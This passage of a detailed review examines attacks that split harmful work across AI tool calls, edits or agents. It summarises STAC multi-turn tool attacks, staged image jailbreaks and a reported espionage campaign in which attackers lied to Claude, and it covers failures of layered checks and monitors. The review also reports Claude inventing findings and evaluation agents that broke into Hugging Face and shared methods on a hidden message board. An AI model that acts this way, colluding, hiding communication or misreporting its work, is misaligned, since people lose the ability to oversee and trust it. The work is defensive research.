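The earlier steps may also make the agent more likely to comply with the final request. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues found that the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the final goal, without any preparation, succeeded 72.8% of the time. Some of this difference may come from the number of attempts, because the full attack allowed three and the single request only one. Over all 483 cases, GPT-4.1's failure rate rose from 87.4% to 93.4% between the first and third attempts.

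The earlier conversation was also synthetic. Li and colleagues inserted a record in which the agent appeared to have compressed the document and deleted the original, then asked it to carry out the last step. They argue that an attacker could do the same by hijacking an account or by using agent software that accepts old message logs. That is plausible for some products. For the rest, the experiment shows that an agent will usually finish a job it seems to have started, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would have carried out every step.

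The attacker also knew which tools the agent had, what data was stored and how everything was initially set up. An insider or a company's own security testers might know this, but an outsider usually wouldn't. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test on real file and browser tools connected through MCP, in which the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. The attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5%.

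This lower figure is probably a better guide to the risk from outsiders, although it rests on 32 tasks and one model. Missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop, because the tools and tasks changed too. On the same 32 tasks, an attacker who improvised without a prepared chain succeeded 12.5% of the time. Preparing a chain nearly tripled the success rate, which supports STAC's main idea better than the 91.2% does.

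GPT-4.1 planned the attacks, judged whether they had worked, and was also one of the targets. The tool calls ran in a test environment, so the judge could assess actual changes and not just the agent's account of them. Li and colleagues ran each condition once. They also discarded chains that could not be carried out, so the remaining chains may be easier to execute than those for a random set of harmful goals.

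### Instructions that help at first

Li and colleagues tested five defences on GPT-4.1. All of them work through the agent's instructions, so an operator can add them without retraining the model:

| Defence | Attack success, first attempt | Attack success, by third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Marking the user's text to set it apart from the operator's | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Warning about ten known kinds of failure | 85.1% | 93.2% |
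| Summarising the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weighing harms against benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Guidance learned from past attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The harm-benefit instruction tells the agent to consider everyone a call might affect, in light of the full conversation. It had the largest effect at first, cutting success by 28.8 points. The planning model then adapted to the agent's refusals, which fell from 30% of cases on the first attempt to 6% on the third. By then the instruction cut success by less than 7 points.

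ToolShield lasted longer and was still worth about 15 points after three attempts. But it had an advantage because its guidance came from earlier attacks in the same environments. An operator who has just connected a new tool would have no earlier attacks to use.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a larger effect for ToolShield on MT-AgentRisk, a test collection released with it. ToolShield cut the average attack success rate from 84% to 55%. The paper's own method, which intervenes when a conversation starts to drift towards harm, cut it to 25% but made the agents slightly less useful on ordinary tasks.

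The harm-benefit instruction also worked less well on other models. Compared with no defence, it lowered first-attempt success by about 14 points on Qwen3-32B, 10 on Mistral Small and 8 on Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues suggest that the instruction depends on how well a model reasons, but this is a guess because the models differ in many other ways.

When Li and colleagues showed the planning model the exact wording of the defence and told it to get around it, the attacks' success rate fell by 7 to 10 points. The planner had stopped letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step and instead used explicit excuses, which the agent recognised more easily. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack's success depends on the sequence of steps, not on clever wording. The planner may also have simply used the information badly. A competent attacker who learned nothing useful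 from the defence could ignore it and do as well as before, so the result doesn't show that publishing a defence makes it stronger.

All five defences rely on the agent to police itself. Li and colleagues did not test separate models that review a whole plan, such as the Compositional Intent Verifier.

### Editing a picture in stages

Image services have a similar weakness when users build a picture through a series of edits. Each edit passes the service's checks, but the service would have refused to make the final picture from a single request.

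In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 150 requests that four services all refused and turned them into 1,070 sequences of edits. Human raters judged 62.3% of the sequences successful on GPT-4o, 54.8% on GPT-4V, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The abstract reports a success rate of over 60%, but only GPT-4o reached that rate on this measure. In a smaller comparison that counted requests instead of sequences, the attack succeeded for at least 60% of requests on every service, but each request had several sequences and so several chances to succeed.

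About four fifths of the sequences involved written slogans, so the results are better evidence about offensive text in pictures than about violent or sexual scenes. All four services have since been replaced.

Wang and colleagues blame filters that focus on the current instruction and give too little weight to the conversation and the picture about to be generated. They tested a simple remedy on 40 attacks that had succeeded. Asking the model to describe the picture before generating it blocked only 26% on average. Asking it to decide whether the picture would be safe blocked 94%, and asking for both blocked 97%. The attacker did not adapt to these instructions, and the STAC results give reason to doubt that they would work against one who did. Because all 40 cases were attacks, the test also didn't measure how many harmless edits the instructions would block.

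Because Wang and colleagues kept only requests that the services had refused, direct requests scored zero by construction. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, avoided this problem. They wrote several kinds of request for the same harmful target image, including a single text request, one edit to an existing picture, and a sequence of four steps. Three language models judged the results:

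| Model | Single text request | One edit | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

For the two commercial systems, four steps were only 5 to 10 points riskier than a single text request. Much of that increase appeared with a single edit, and going from one edit to four steps added just 2.3 points for each system. Working from an existing picture may therefore matter as much as dividing the task.

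Four-step attacks succeeded less often than single requests on the open models Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, as they did on all eight open models that Lee and colleagues tested both ways. These models seldom refuse anything, so an attacker gains little by going step by step, and each extra edit is another chance for the model to spoil the picture. A low success rate here probably reflects weaker editing rather than greater caution.

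More recent evidence suggests why a late edit can get through. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) compares how image editors respond to safe and unsafe pictures under different instructions. When the instruction was clearly harmful, Gemini allowed about 13% of edits and GPT about 18%, with almost no difference between safe and unsafe pictures. When the instruction was neutral, the systems allowed fewer edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones, by 13.6 and 15.7 percentage points, but still allowed most of them. In a staged attack, the picture may already be close to the forbidden result when the last bland instruction arrives, but these systems mainly judge the instruction. The experiment used single edits, so it supports this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

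### An espionage campaign in small tasks

Attackers have also divided up harmful work in real operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

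The group's software divided each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents did not have the wider context. The software tracked progress and combined the results. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Jones and colleagues used a weaker model for the forbidden parts in their experiments, but these attackers needed only separate conversations with one capable model. They also lied to it, claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to persuading Claude to take part, so the case shows that capable attackers divide work this way against real targets, but not how far they would have got by dividing the work alone.

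Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its scale and persistence. At its peak it sent thousands of requests, several per second. A smaller or slower campaign would have been harder to notice. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them. It has since improved its filters for hacking and begun work on earlier detection of attacks spread over many sessions.

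In the August 2026 commentary *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites the campaign as a case in which safety did not carry over from single agents to a group. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring failed once the attackers had distributed the tasks. That is a fair description of the early stages, but monitoring of the activity as a whole eventually caught the attackers.

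Anderson also discusses a 2026 incident in which nobody had divided the work on purpose. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and set up a hidden message board where they shared ways to break in. Some agents cited the others' behaviour as a reason to continue. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and was using models with weakened refusals, so the incident does not show whether its normal safeguards would have stopped them.

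## What developers' published rules say about combined tools

Developers' documents show which combinations of tools they had considered before an attacker or researcher tried them. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how a model should respond. In a system card, published alongside a new product, the developer reports the risks it looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added.

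OpenAI's usage policies apply to all its services, so a prohibited result is prohibited whichever tools produce it. These policies bind the customer, and OpenAI enforces them largely by monitoring for abuse and acting against accounts. An agent also needs rules that apply as it chooses its next tool call, and the system cards are the best public record of those rules.

### ChatGPT agent and its successor

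OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combined a browser, a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company warned that prompt injection could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools available at the same time. It therefore launched the agent with several features limited or missing:

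- It switched off ChatGPT's memory, so that hidden instructions could not extract what the assistant had remembered about the user.
- It limited the terminal to GET requests, the ordinary kind that fetches a page or file, and only to download images or certain datasets.
- It added a "watch mode". Once the browser was somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in bank account, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

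The terminal rule does not by itself stop data from leaking, because a GET request can carry data out in its URL, as EchoLeak's image requests did. The protection therefore depends on which servers the terminal may contact, and OpenAI gives only examples of those.

OpenAI also tested how well the model resisted attacks in the browser, and compared it with two versions of Operator, an earlier browser agent:

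| Share of attacks resisted | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

All three systems did worst on the last test, the only one that requires a chain of tools, because the agent has to collect the data and then send it. ChatGPT agent was also slightly worse than the o3 version of Operator at resisting both kinds of theft, and it had more tools that could be used to steal data. The tests covered the model without the filters and confirmations around it, and their scenarios drew on attacks that OpenAI's testers had already identified, so the scores don't estimate how often theft would succeed against the finished product.

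The agent also had to ask the user to confirm actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email. It did so in 91% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in every test that involved completing a financial transaction. Confirmation doesn't stop a user who wants a prohibited action, so OpenAI had separately trained the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. It refused 89% of them, compared with 98% for Operator on o3.

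OpenAI now marks its launch post *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) as outdated. It introduced newer agents, called dots, in September 2026. A dot is always on, has its own computer and works across whatever apps the user connects. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two safeguards for this setup. Users can set their own preferences through Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

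Some of the 2025 limits have loosened. Dots have a memory, and since 2 December they can sign in to websites with saved passwords, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. If the passwords are stored in 1Password, the model never sees them, but this doesn't protect the account itself. Under watch mode, a logged-in session was a reason to keep the user at the screen. An always-on agent is meant to work while the user is elsewhere, so much more now depends on the separate check. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

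OpenAI lets users opt in to Lockdown Mode, which breaks up the dangerous combination by restricting outbound requests. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* that the mode is meant for a small set of users. Users who don't turn it on keep both the useful features and the risk they carry.

### When a document is silent

A combination that these cards don't mention may still be protected. OpenAI states in the ChatGPT agent card that it lists only some of its protections against injection, and that it leaves out details of attacks so as not to help future attackers. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside inventory of what developers have documented, lists "None found" under the agent's conduct on the web, but adds that the rules are probably similar to those for ChatGPT.

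A written rule also doesn't prove that a safeguard works. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that its public text may omit details and that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that Copilot's code sandboxes had no network traffic, but Cato's researchers sent data out of one.

Cards also can't cover every combination. Business customers can add their own connectors to ChatGPT through MCP, and OpenAI can't have tested an agent before release with a connector that a customer wrote after the agent's release.

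### Three checks on one picture

Developers have published more useful numbers on image generation than on any other combination. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, a chat model reads the conversation and an image generator draws the result. The chat model can refuse, and if it doesn't, a check on the prompt can stop the request before it reaches the generator. Another safety model then examines the text and any input pictures, and later the finished picture before the user sees it.

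More checks catch more harm, but they also block more legitimate requests. OpenAI measured both effects for the image generator it added to GPT-4o in March 2025, using thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With only the prompt and picture checks, 4.5% of outputs broke OpenAI's policies. Adding refusals by the chat model cut this to 2.9%, but raised the share of permitted requests wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. These were borderline requests from people testing the limits, so ordinary users would have met fewer refusals. Even so, the tradeoff was poor, because policy violations fell by only about a third while wrongful refusals more than doubled.

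OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for each layer of checks. OpenAI gave the system prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, let it generate them, and had a language model judge each result ten times. It then measured which of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught. The system's "thinking mode" adds reasoning and tools, including live web search.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
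|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The prompt check adds less than its score suggests, because the picture check would have caught most of what it catches. In standard mode, 60 of the 685 forbidden pictures were caught only by the prompt check.

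The table also gives a rough answer to whether the two checks have the same blind spots. If they failed independently, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

- standard mode: 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%, or about 20 pictures
- thinking mode: 23.1% × 52.2% = 12.0%, or about 56 pictures

The actual numbers were 27 and 58, so the checks overlap somewhat in standard mode and hardly at all in thinking mode. That is less overlap than one might fear from two safeguards made by the same company. But if the judge that decided which pictures were forbidden has the same weaknesses as the checks, the count omits some forbidden pictures.

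Adding tools and reasoning left the overall result almost unchanged, but more of the prevention now happens before the checks. In thinking mode, the model turns many harmful requests into harmless pictures, so fewer forbidden pictures reach the checks. The checks miss 12.5% of those that do, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. This may be because the remaining cases are harder, or because the model researches and elaborates the user's prompt, so the prompt reveals less about the final picture. The card doesn't provide enough evidence to confirm either explanation, because OpenAI didn't test web search separately from reasoning, and the 6,944 pictures came from running the same prompts more than once.

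For the next version, OpenAI reported only the combined outcome. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, gives the share of hostile prompts that led to a forbidden picture on the user's screen. It was 1.09% for one of the two new models and 1.41% for the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. The Images 2.0 figure is also nearly twice what the April card implies, which suggests that the choice of test prompts affects the results more than the change of model does.

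How much each layer contributed varied widely by topic. With the better of the two new models, the checks blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, and only 10.4% produced a safe picture. For political prompts, the checks blocked 9.2%, and 90.4% produced a safe picture. A fault in the checks would therefore matter far more for sexual images than for political ones. Some topics had very few prompts. The rate of forbidden extremist pictures fell from 2.56% to zero, but these percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the improvement is a single picture.

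OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November with its own card. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts output at 4 billion images a week across OpenAI's products. If one in a thousand of those images came from a request like the ones in the September test, a miss rate of 1.09% would let through about 44,000 forbidden images each week.

Rules written for text don't automatically work for images. A bioweapons expert who examined test images from Images 2.0 found that a few were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI responded by writing an image-specific version of its biological policy and applying it to every input and output. The same rule can also be applied differently in the API and in ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the API's output check blocks images that ChatGPT generates. This is one person's experience, but it shows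 why it matters that a system card describes particular configurations.

### A photograph and a search engine

Suppose a developer tells its model not to name a stranger from a photograph, but also gives it a web-search tool. The model is allowed to describe what it sees, including any school crest or street sign, and to search for either. Neither action breaks the rule, but together they may reveal who the person is or where they live.

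Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT agent should not research online to "fetch or infer" personal data for which people have high expectations of privacy. The word "infer" covers conclusions that the agent assembles from harmless facts. OpenAI reports that the agent correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks.

It is less clear whether the rule holds when a task begins with a photograph and continues with a search. The card's tests that combine text with an image cover hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not identifying people. The privacy score doesn't separate tasks with photographs from tasks without them. OpenAI's more recent card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also has separate headings for vision and prompt injection, but some tests under either heading may combine the two.

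A stricter rule, under which a model refused to work out any location from a picture, would be easy to write, but it would make the model useless to a tourist who wants the name of a church. The same skill applied to a photo of someone's front door could help a stalker. The two cases differ in whose privacy is at stake, and there is no reason for either the image tool or the search tool to record that.

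### Editing pictures of real people

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. Rules for creating pictures from scratch are poorly suited to this kind of editing, because a picture of an adult in a swimsuit may be acceptable if the generator invented the person but is abuse if it was made from a colleague's photo on the company website.

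Separate checks on the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture each lack necessary information. The request may be a bland instruction to change someone's clothes, the photograph is innocent, and the finished picture might pass if nobody knew that its subject was real. The judgement depends on whether that person consented, which none of the three shows. Spreading the change over several edits makes the problem worse.

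OpenAI's September card addresses part of this. To the layers described in April, it adds an analysis of the input picture and the prompt together, meant to detect malicious edits. This is the right approach, since the harm lies in the relation between the two. However, the published results don't report this harm separately. OpenAI groups compromising depictions of real people with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and more in an "other" category, where 1.64% of prompts still produced a forbidden picture.

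Lawmakers have taken a more direct approach. According to the European Commission, an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. The advantage of banning a result is that a developer can't comply by showing that two tools each passed their own checks. The developer still has to work out how the software should recognise that result.

Video adds more channels to combine. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes safety models that check the video generator's prompts, frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions. A transcript records the words but not the voice, so detecting a convincing imitation of a real person's voice would need some other check.

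### Confidential data in an approved tool

ChatGPT agent, using a connector and a browser, could put confidential data in the wrong place, much as the agent with Schneider and colleagues' planning tool did. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that has access to a user's Drive or email and types personal information into an online form.

OpenAI lists two safeguards for this risk, user confirmation and watch mode, and both rely on the user noticing the problem. Someone looking at a completed form may not know which line came from a restricted file, and an employee who clicks "confirm" may not have the authority to release that information.

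OpenAI tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of such a disclosure, and it passed all eight. The result is encouraging, but eight tasks are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate. An agent that failed 31% of the time would still pass all eight about once in twenty tries.

### Which rule gives way

In all three cases, someone has to decide what happens when the rules for one tool and the rules for another both apply. The simplest approach is to follow the strictest rule. Claude Code's permissions do this by putting deny rules first, and the image checks do it by letting any one check block a picture. An algorithm can apply this principle to a whole chain of tools, as a later section explains.

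Its cost is refused work, which accumulates. If each of n checks wrongly blocks a share f of permitted requests, and they err independently, then the share that gets through is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If five checks each independently block 5% of permitted requests by mistake, only about 77% of those requests get through. Applying the stricter rule also presumes that one rule is stricter than the other. If one rule requires a full record of everything an agent read and another forbids storing personal data, neither is stricter, and the agent can't obey both. The principle also doesn't help with a policy gap, where there is no strict rule to apply.

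Another option is to let the most specific rule win, as lawyers often do. A company's own staff directory could then be an exception to a general ban on looking up personal data. This preserves useful work, but anyone who can write a narrow exception can defeat a broad protection. The approach also fails in the cases that combinations produce. One rule is more specific than another only if the other covers all of its cases. A rule about editing photographs and a rule about real people only overlap, because some edits involve no people and some pictures of real people involve no editing. Somebody has to write a third rule for the overlap, as OpenAI did when it adapted its biological policy to images.

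OpenAI's main method for guiding its models is an order of authority it calls the chain of command. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that models should follow this chain, which includes the Model Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A stranger's web page is not on that list, so models should ignore instructions on it. This is a good answer to prompt injection, but only if the model can tell where an instruction came from.

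An order of authority determines whose instructions take priority, but not where data may go. A confidential record has no rank in that order, and a user entitled to give instructions may still ask for something the record's owner would forbid. The order also doesn't help when two conflicting rules come from the same level. For example, OpenAI wants its agents to complete research tasks and to respect the privacy of the people they research, and the model has to weigh the two. Worked examples could guide it, but *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a detailed outside review of an earlier version of the spec, found that the examples were too often set in the "most convenient world", where the right answer is easy.

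## What can be proved about safe parts and unsafe wholes

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied whether connecting secure systems produces a secure whole. A proof on this question applies to every system that meets its assumptions, including products that nobody has attacked yet. With AI agents, the hard part is usually meeting those assumptions.

### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference, a strict definition of keeping a secret. It divides users into a high group, who handle secrets, and a low group, who must not learn them. A system has noninterference if removing the high users' inputs from any sequence of inputs would not change the outputs the low users see. The definition therefore rules out hints about a secret as well as copies of it.

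Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) write in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* that this works only for systems whose outputs follow entirely from their inputs. For systems that also involve chance, they describe a broader property called deducibility security, under which nothing the low users see lets them rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each have a property of this kind and lose it when someone connects them. A small example shows how. Program A receives a secret bit s, which is 0 or 1. A picks a random bit r and passes it privately to program B, while B picks a random bit q and passes it privately to A. Each program then publishes one bit:

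- A publishes s ⊕ r ⊕ q
- B publishes r ⊕ q

The sign ⊕ means addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. A's public bit alone reveals nothing about the bits A received, because r could have been 0 or 1, and the same holds for B's public bit because of q. But the two public bits differ exactly when s is 1, so anyone who sees both learns the secret.

The example depends on feedback, since each program sends something to the other. Zakinthinos and Lee later proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, similarly found that a family of confidentiality properties generally hold when two systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the other, but that most can fail under feedback. A few hold even with feedback, including restrictiveness, which Brackin and colleagues adopted for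 this reason.

Tool calls create feedback in an agent, because the result of each call returns to the model and influences the next one. An operator who connects separately approved tools therefore can't assume that the combined system will preserve confidentiality. Proving one of the properties that are more likely to hold when parts are combined would require an exact description of the model's behavior, which developers don't have.

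### The Chinese Wall

Some access rules depend on what a person has already read. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised one for financial analysts, who must not hold inside information about two competing clients. Suppose a firm advises two oil companies and a bank. A new analyst may open any client's files. After opening one oil company's files, the analyst may still open the bank's but not the other oil company's.

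No fixed label on the files can express this rule, because the same request is allowed for one analyst and forbidden for another. A per-call check with no memory of earlier calls can't enforce it either.

Brewer and Nash also found that two people can each follow the rule and still defeat it. One analyst reads about Oil Company A and records what they learned in the bank's files. A second analyst, who works on Oil Company B, is allowed to read those files and learns about the competitor. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let analysts write to a company's files only if they can't read identifiable information about any other company. This restriction is severe, since an analyst with access to two clients' files can then write to neither. Agents that share a folder or a memory could leak information in the same way, and a similar restriction would stop them from doing much of their work.

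### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI agents. The theory starts with a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule states that certain capabilities together make another one available. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that can be reached from A through the rules. To compute it, start with A and repeat one step until nothing new appears:

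C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose ingredients are all in Cᵢ

Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

Let u1 be reading a secret, u2 sending data out, and f a leak, which is forbidden. The only rule is that u1 and u2 together make f possible. Then:

- cl({u1}) = {u1}
- cl({u2}) = {u2}
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe one. The entire proof is a pair of capabilities that are each safe alone but unsafe together. The sets may belong to two tools of one agent or to two agents that work together.

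The result requires a rule with at least two ingredients. If every rule had only one, anything reachable from the pair would be reachable from u1 or u2 alone, so checking them separately would be enough.

Rules can also form chains. In Spera's example, a trip-booking agent starts out able to interpret the request and access the traveller's profile. These two capabilities lead to flight and hotel searches, then a price comparison, then bookings, and eventually a discounted package. After five rounds, the agent has twelve capabilities. An agent could likewise gain a forbidden capability several rounds after starting with tools that an operator approved.

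### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one member. The pair {u1, u2} is an example, but checking every pair would not find all such sets. Label the three conditions of the lethal trifecta p (private data), w (untrusted content) and o (outside communication), and let g be data theft by an attacker, which needs all three:

- cl({p, w}) = {p, w}
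- cl({p, o}) = {p, o}
- cl({w, o}) = {w, o}
- cl({p, w, o}) = {p, w, o, g}

Every pair is safe, and the set of three is minimally unsafe. If the operator also forbids leaks that the agent causes by mistake, {p, o} is already unsafe, and the set of three is no longer minimally unsafe.

Spera proves that a deployment is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set. A deployment that contains one must be unsafe, because adding capabilities never removes anything from the closure. Conversely, if a deployment is unsafe, discarding capabilities until no more can be removed without making the rest safe leaves a minimal unsafe set.

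The closure is also quick to compute. For each rule, a program counts the missing ingredients, lowers the count whenever one appears, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k ingredients per rule, the running time is proportional to n + mk. An operator can therefore run the calculation once for the tools it plans to install, and again whenever it adds a connector, without examining every possible combination in a large catalogue.

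Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. That would rule out any fast method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists reject. The claim conflicts with Spera's definitions. A set is minimally unsafe if its closure contains something forbidden but removing any one member leaves a set whose closure does not. Testing a set of b capabilities therefore takes b + 1 quick closure calculations, or four for the trifecta. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a follow-up that translates the theory into a simple database language, repeats the claim.

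Listing every minimal unsafe set can be slow because there may be so many. Suppose a leak needs 20 ingredients and two different tools can supply each one. Choosing one tool per ingredient gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal unsafe sets. An operator who only wants to check one deployment can compute its closure instead.

Spera also claims that a new capability adds less to the closure when more capabilities are already present. The three-part example contradicts this too. u2 adds only itself when no other capabilities are present, but it adds both itself and the leak when u1 is already there. The main theorem and the test for a particular deployment don't depend on either of these claims.

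### Applying the theorem to real agents

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that joint conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine modest permissions into more powerful ones. Spera presents the contribution as a precise version of these ideas for AI agents, with ways to check those agents.

Spera concludes that no architecture can guarantee safety by checking its components separately, however careful their design. This is true of checks that test only whether each component is safe alone, but strict rules on single tools can still work. If no tool in the system can send data out, u2 never appears and the leak cannot happen, though nobody can use the system to send an email either.

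To show that joint conditions are common, Spera analysed 900 records of tasks that use several tools, from two public collections, and found at least one joint dependency in 383 of them (42.6%). The share was 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. A joint dependency is a step that needs several earlier capabilities at once, as booking a flight might need both a price and a visa check. It doesn't imply that harm occurred or was possible. A model whose rules each require only one capability would therefore misdescribe many ordinary tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how many tool combinations are dangerous.

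The measurement also has weaknesses. An automated rule inferred the dependencies in the first collection, although two people who labelled a tenth of the records agreed fairly well with each other. Both collections date from 2023, and Spera had not yet completed a planned repeat on two other collections.

A bigger problem is that somebody has to know the rules of combination beforehand. The closure contains only what the listed rules produce, so a missing rule can make an unsafe deployment look safe. For example, the calculation would have missed the ReLeak document attack on Copilot unless the operator already knew that saving a file could send data outside.

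A tool that runs code makes this much harder because it can read, transform and send data in ways that no list of its functions covers. The operator could assume that the tool can do anything its sandbox permits, but then the result is only as reliable as the description of the sandbox. Microsoft's description of Copilot's sandboxes was wrong. Spera leaves open how much data is needed to learn the rules reliably from records of past tasks. Those records may also lack combinations that nobody has tried yet.

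Spera points out in the follow-up that, in this theory, adding a capability can make a safe set unsafe but never make an unsafe set safe. The theory therefore can't represent a safeguard as an extra tool. An operator who installs a filter on outgoing messages has to replace "send anything" with "send filtered messages" in the list of capabilities, then decide what the filter lets through.

The theory also considers only what an agent could do, so an agent that can read private files and send email counts as unsafe even if it has never leaked anything. To avoid banning most useful agents, an operator would have to write more rules and split the capabilities more finely, for example by separating public files from confidential ones.

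Rules of this kind can still be useful. *Unsafe Only in Combination* (2026) describes a defence that gives each dangerous combination a weight and repairs a tool call at the lowest cost. Across three collections of agent tasks, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. The evaluation includes the lethal trifecta, a combination that security researchers already knew to look for.

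### Rules that one run cannot settle

The closure describes what an agent could do. A monitor has to judge what the agent is actually doing, and some rules require it to see more than others:

| Rule | What the monitor must see |
|---|---|
| Never delete files from this folder | One tool call |
| Send nothing outside after reading a secret | One whole run, from the start of the task |
| Never read the files of two competitors | Everything this user or agent has read |
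| Don't let a confidential reason affect which meeting times the agent offers | At least two runs, to compare them |

A monitor can enforce the first three rules if it records enough, because the agent breaks each rule at a definite moment. Pandey and colleagues tested a rule of this type with a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limited total amount of disclosure. Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, 20 of 60 runs still exceeded the limit. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

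The last rule in the table is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a set of runs taken together. Noninterference is the classic example, since it compares what happens with and without the secret inputs. McLean shows why one run is not enough by comparing two systems. The first can produce any output whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing about the secret. The second reveals the whole secret by always copying it into the next public output. Any run of the second could also have come from the first, if the first system's outputs happened to match the secret.

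Pandey and colleagues apply this to their scheduling assistant, which may use the fact that a slot is busy but not the reason. For any two runs t and t′, their rule is:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, and hi is the sensitive context. D keeps the part of hi that the agent may use, such as which slots are free. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the parts of it that matter, such as which slots the agent offers. If two runs match in everything the agent may use, they must also match in the parts of the disclosure that matter.

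A single run taken alone always satisfies the rule, because comparing it with itself gives two identical sides. A monitor that sees only one run and never raises a false alarm can therefore never raise an alarm, so it catches no violations. This holds however intelligent the monitor is, because detecting a violation requires information from the other run.

The condition about false alarms matters because without it, a monitor could stop the leak by blocking every message once the agent has read the reasons, which would also block nearly all legitimate replies. The proof rules out a monitor that catches violations without any false alarms, but an imperfect one might still be useful.

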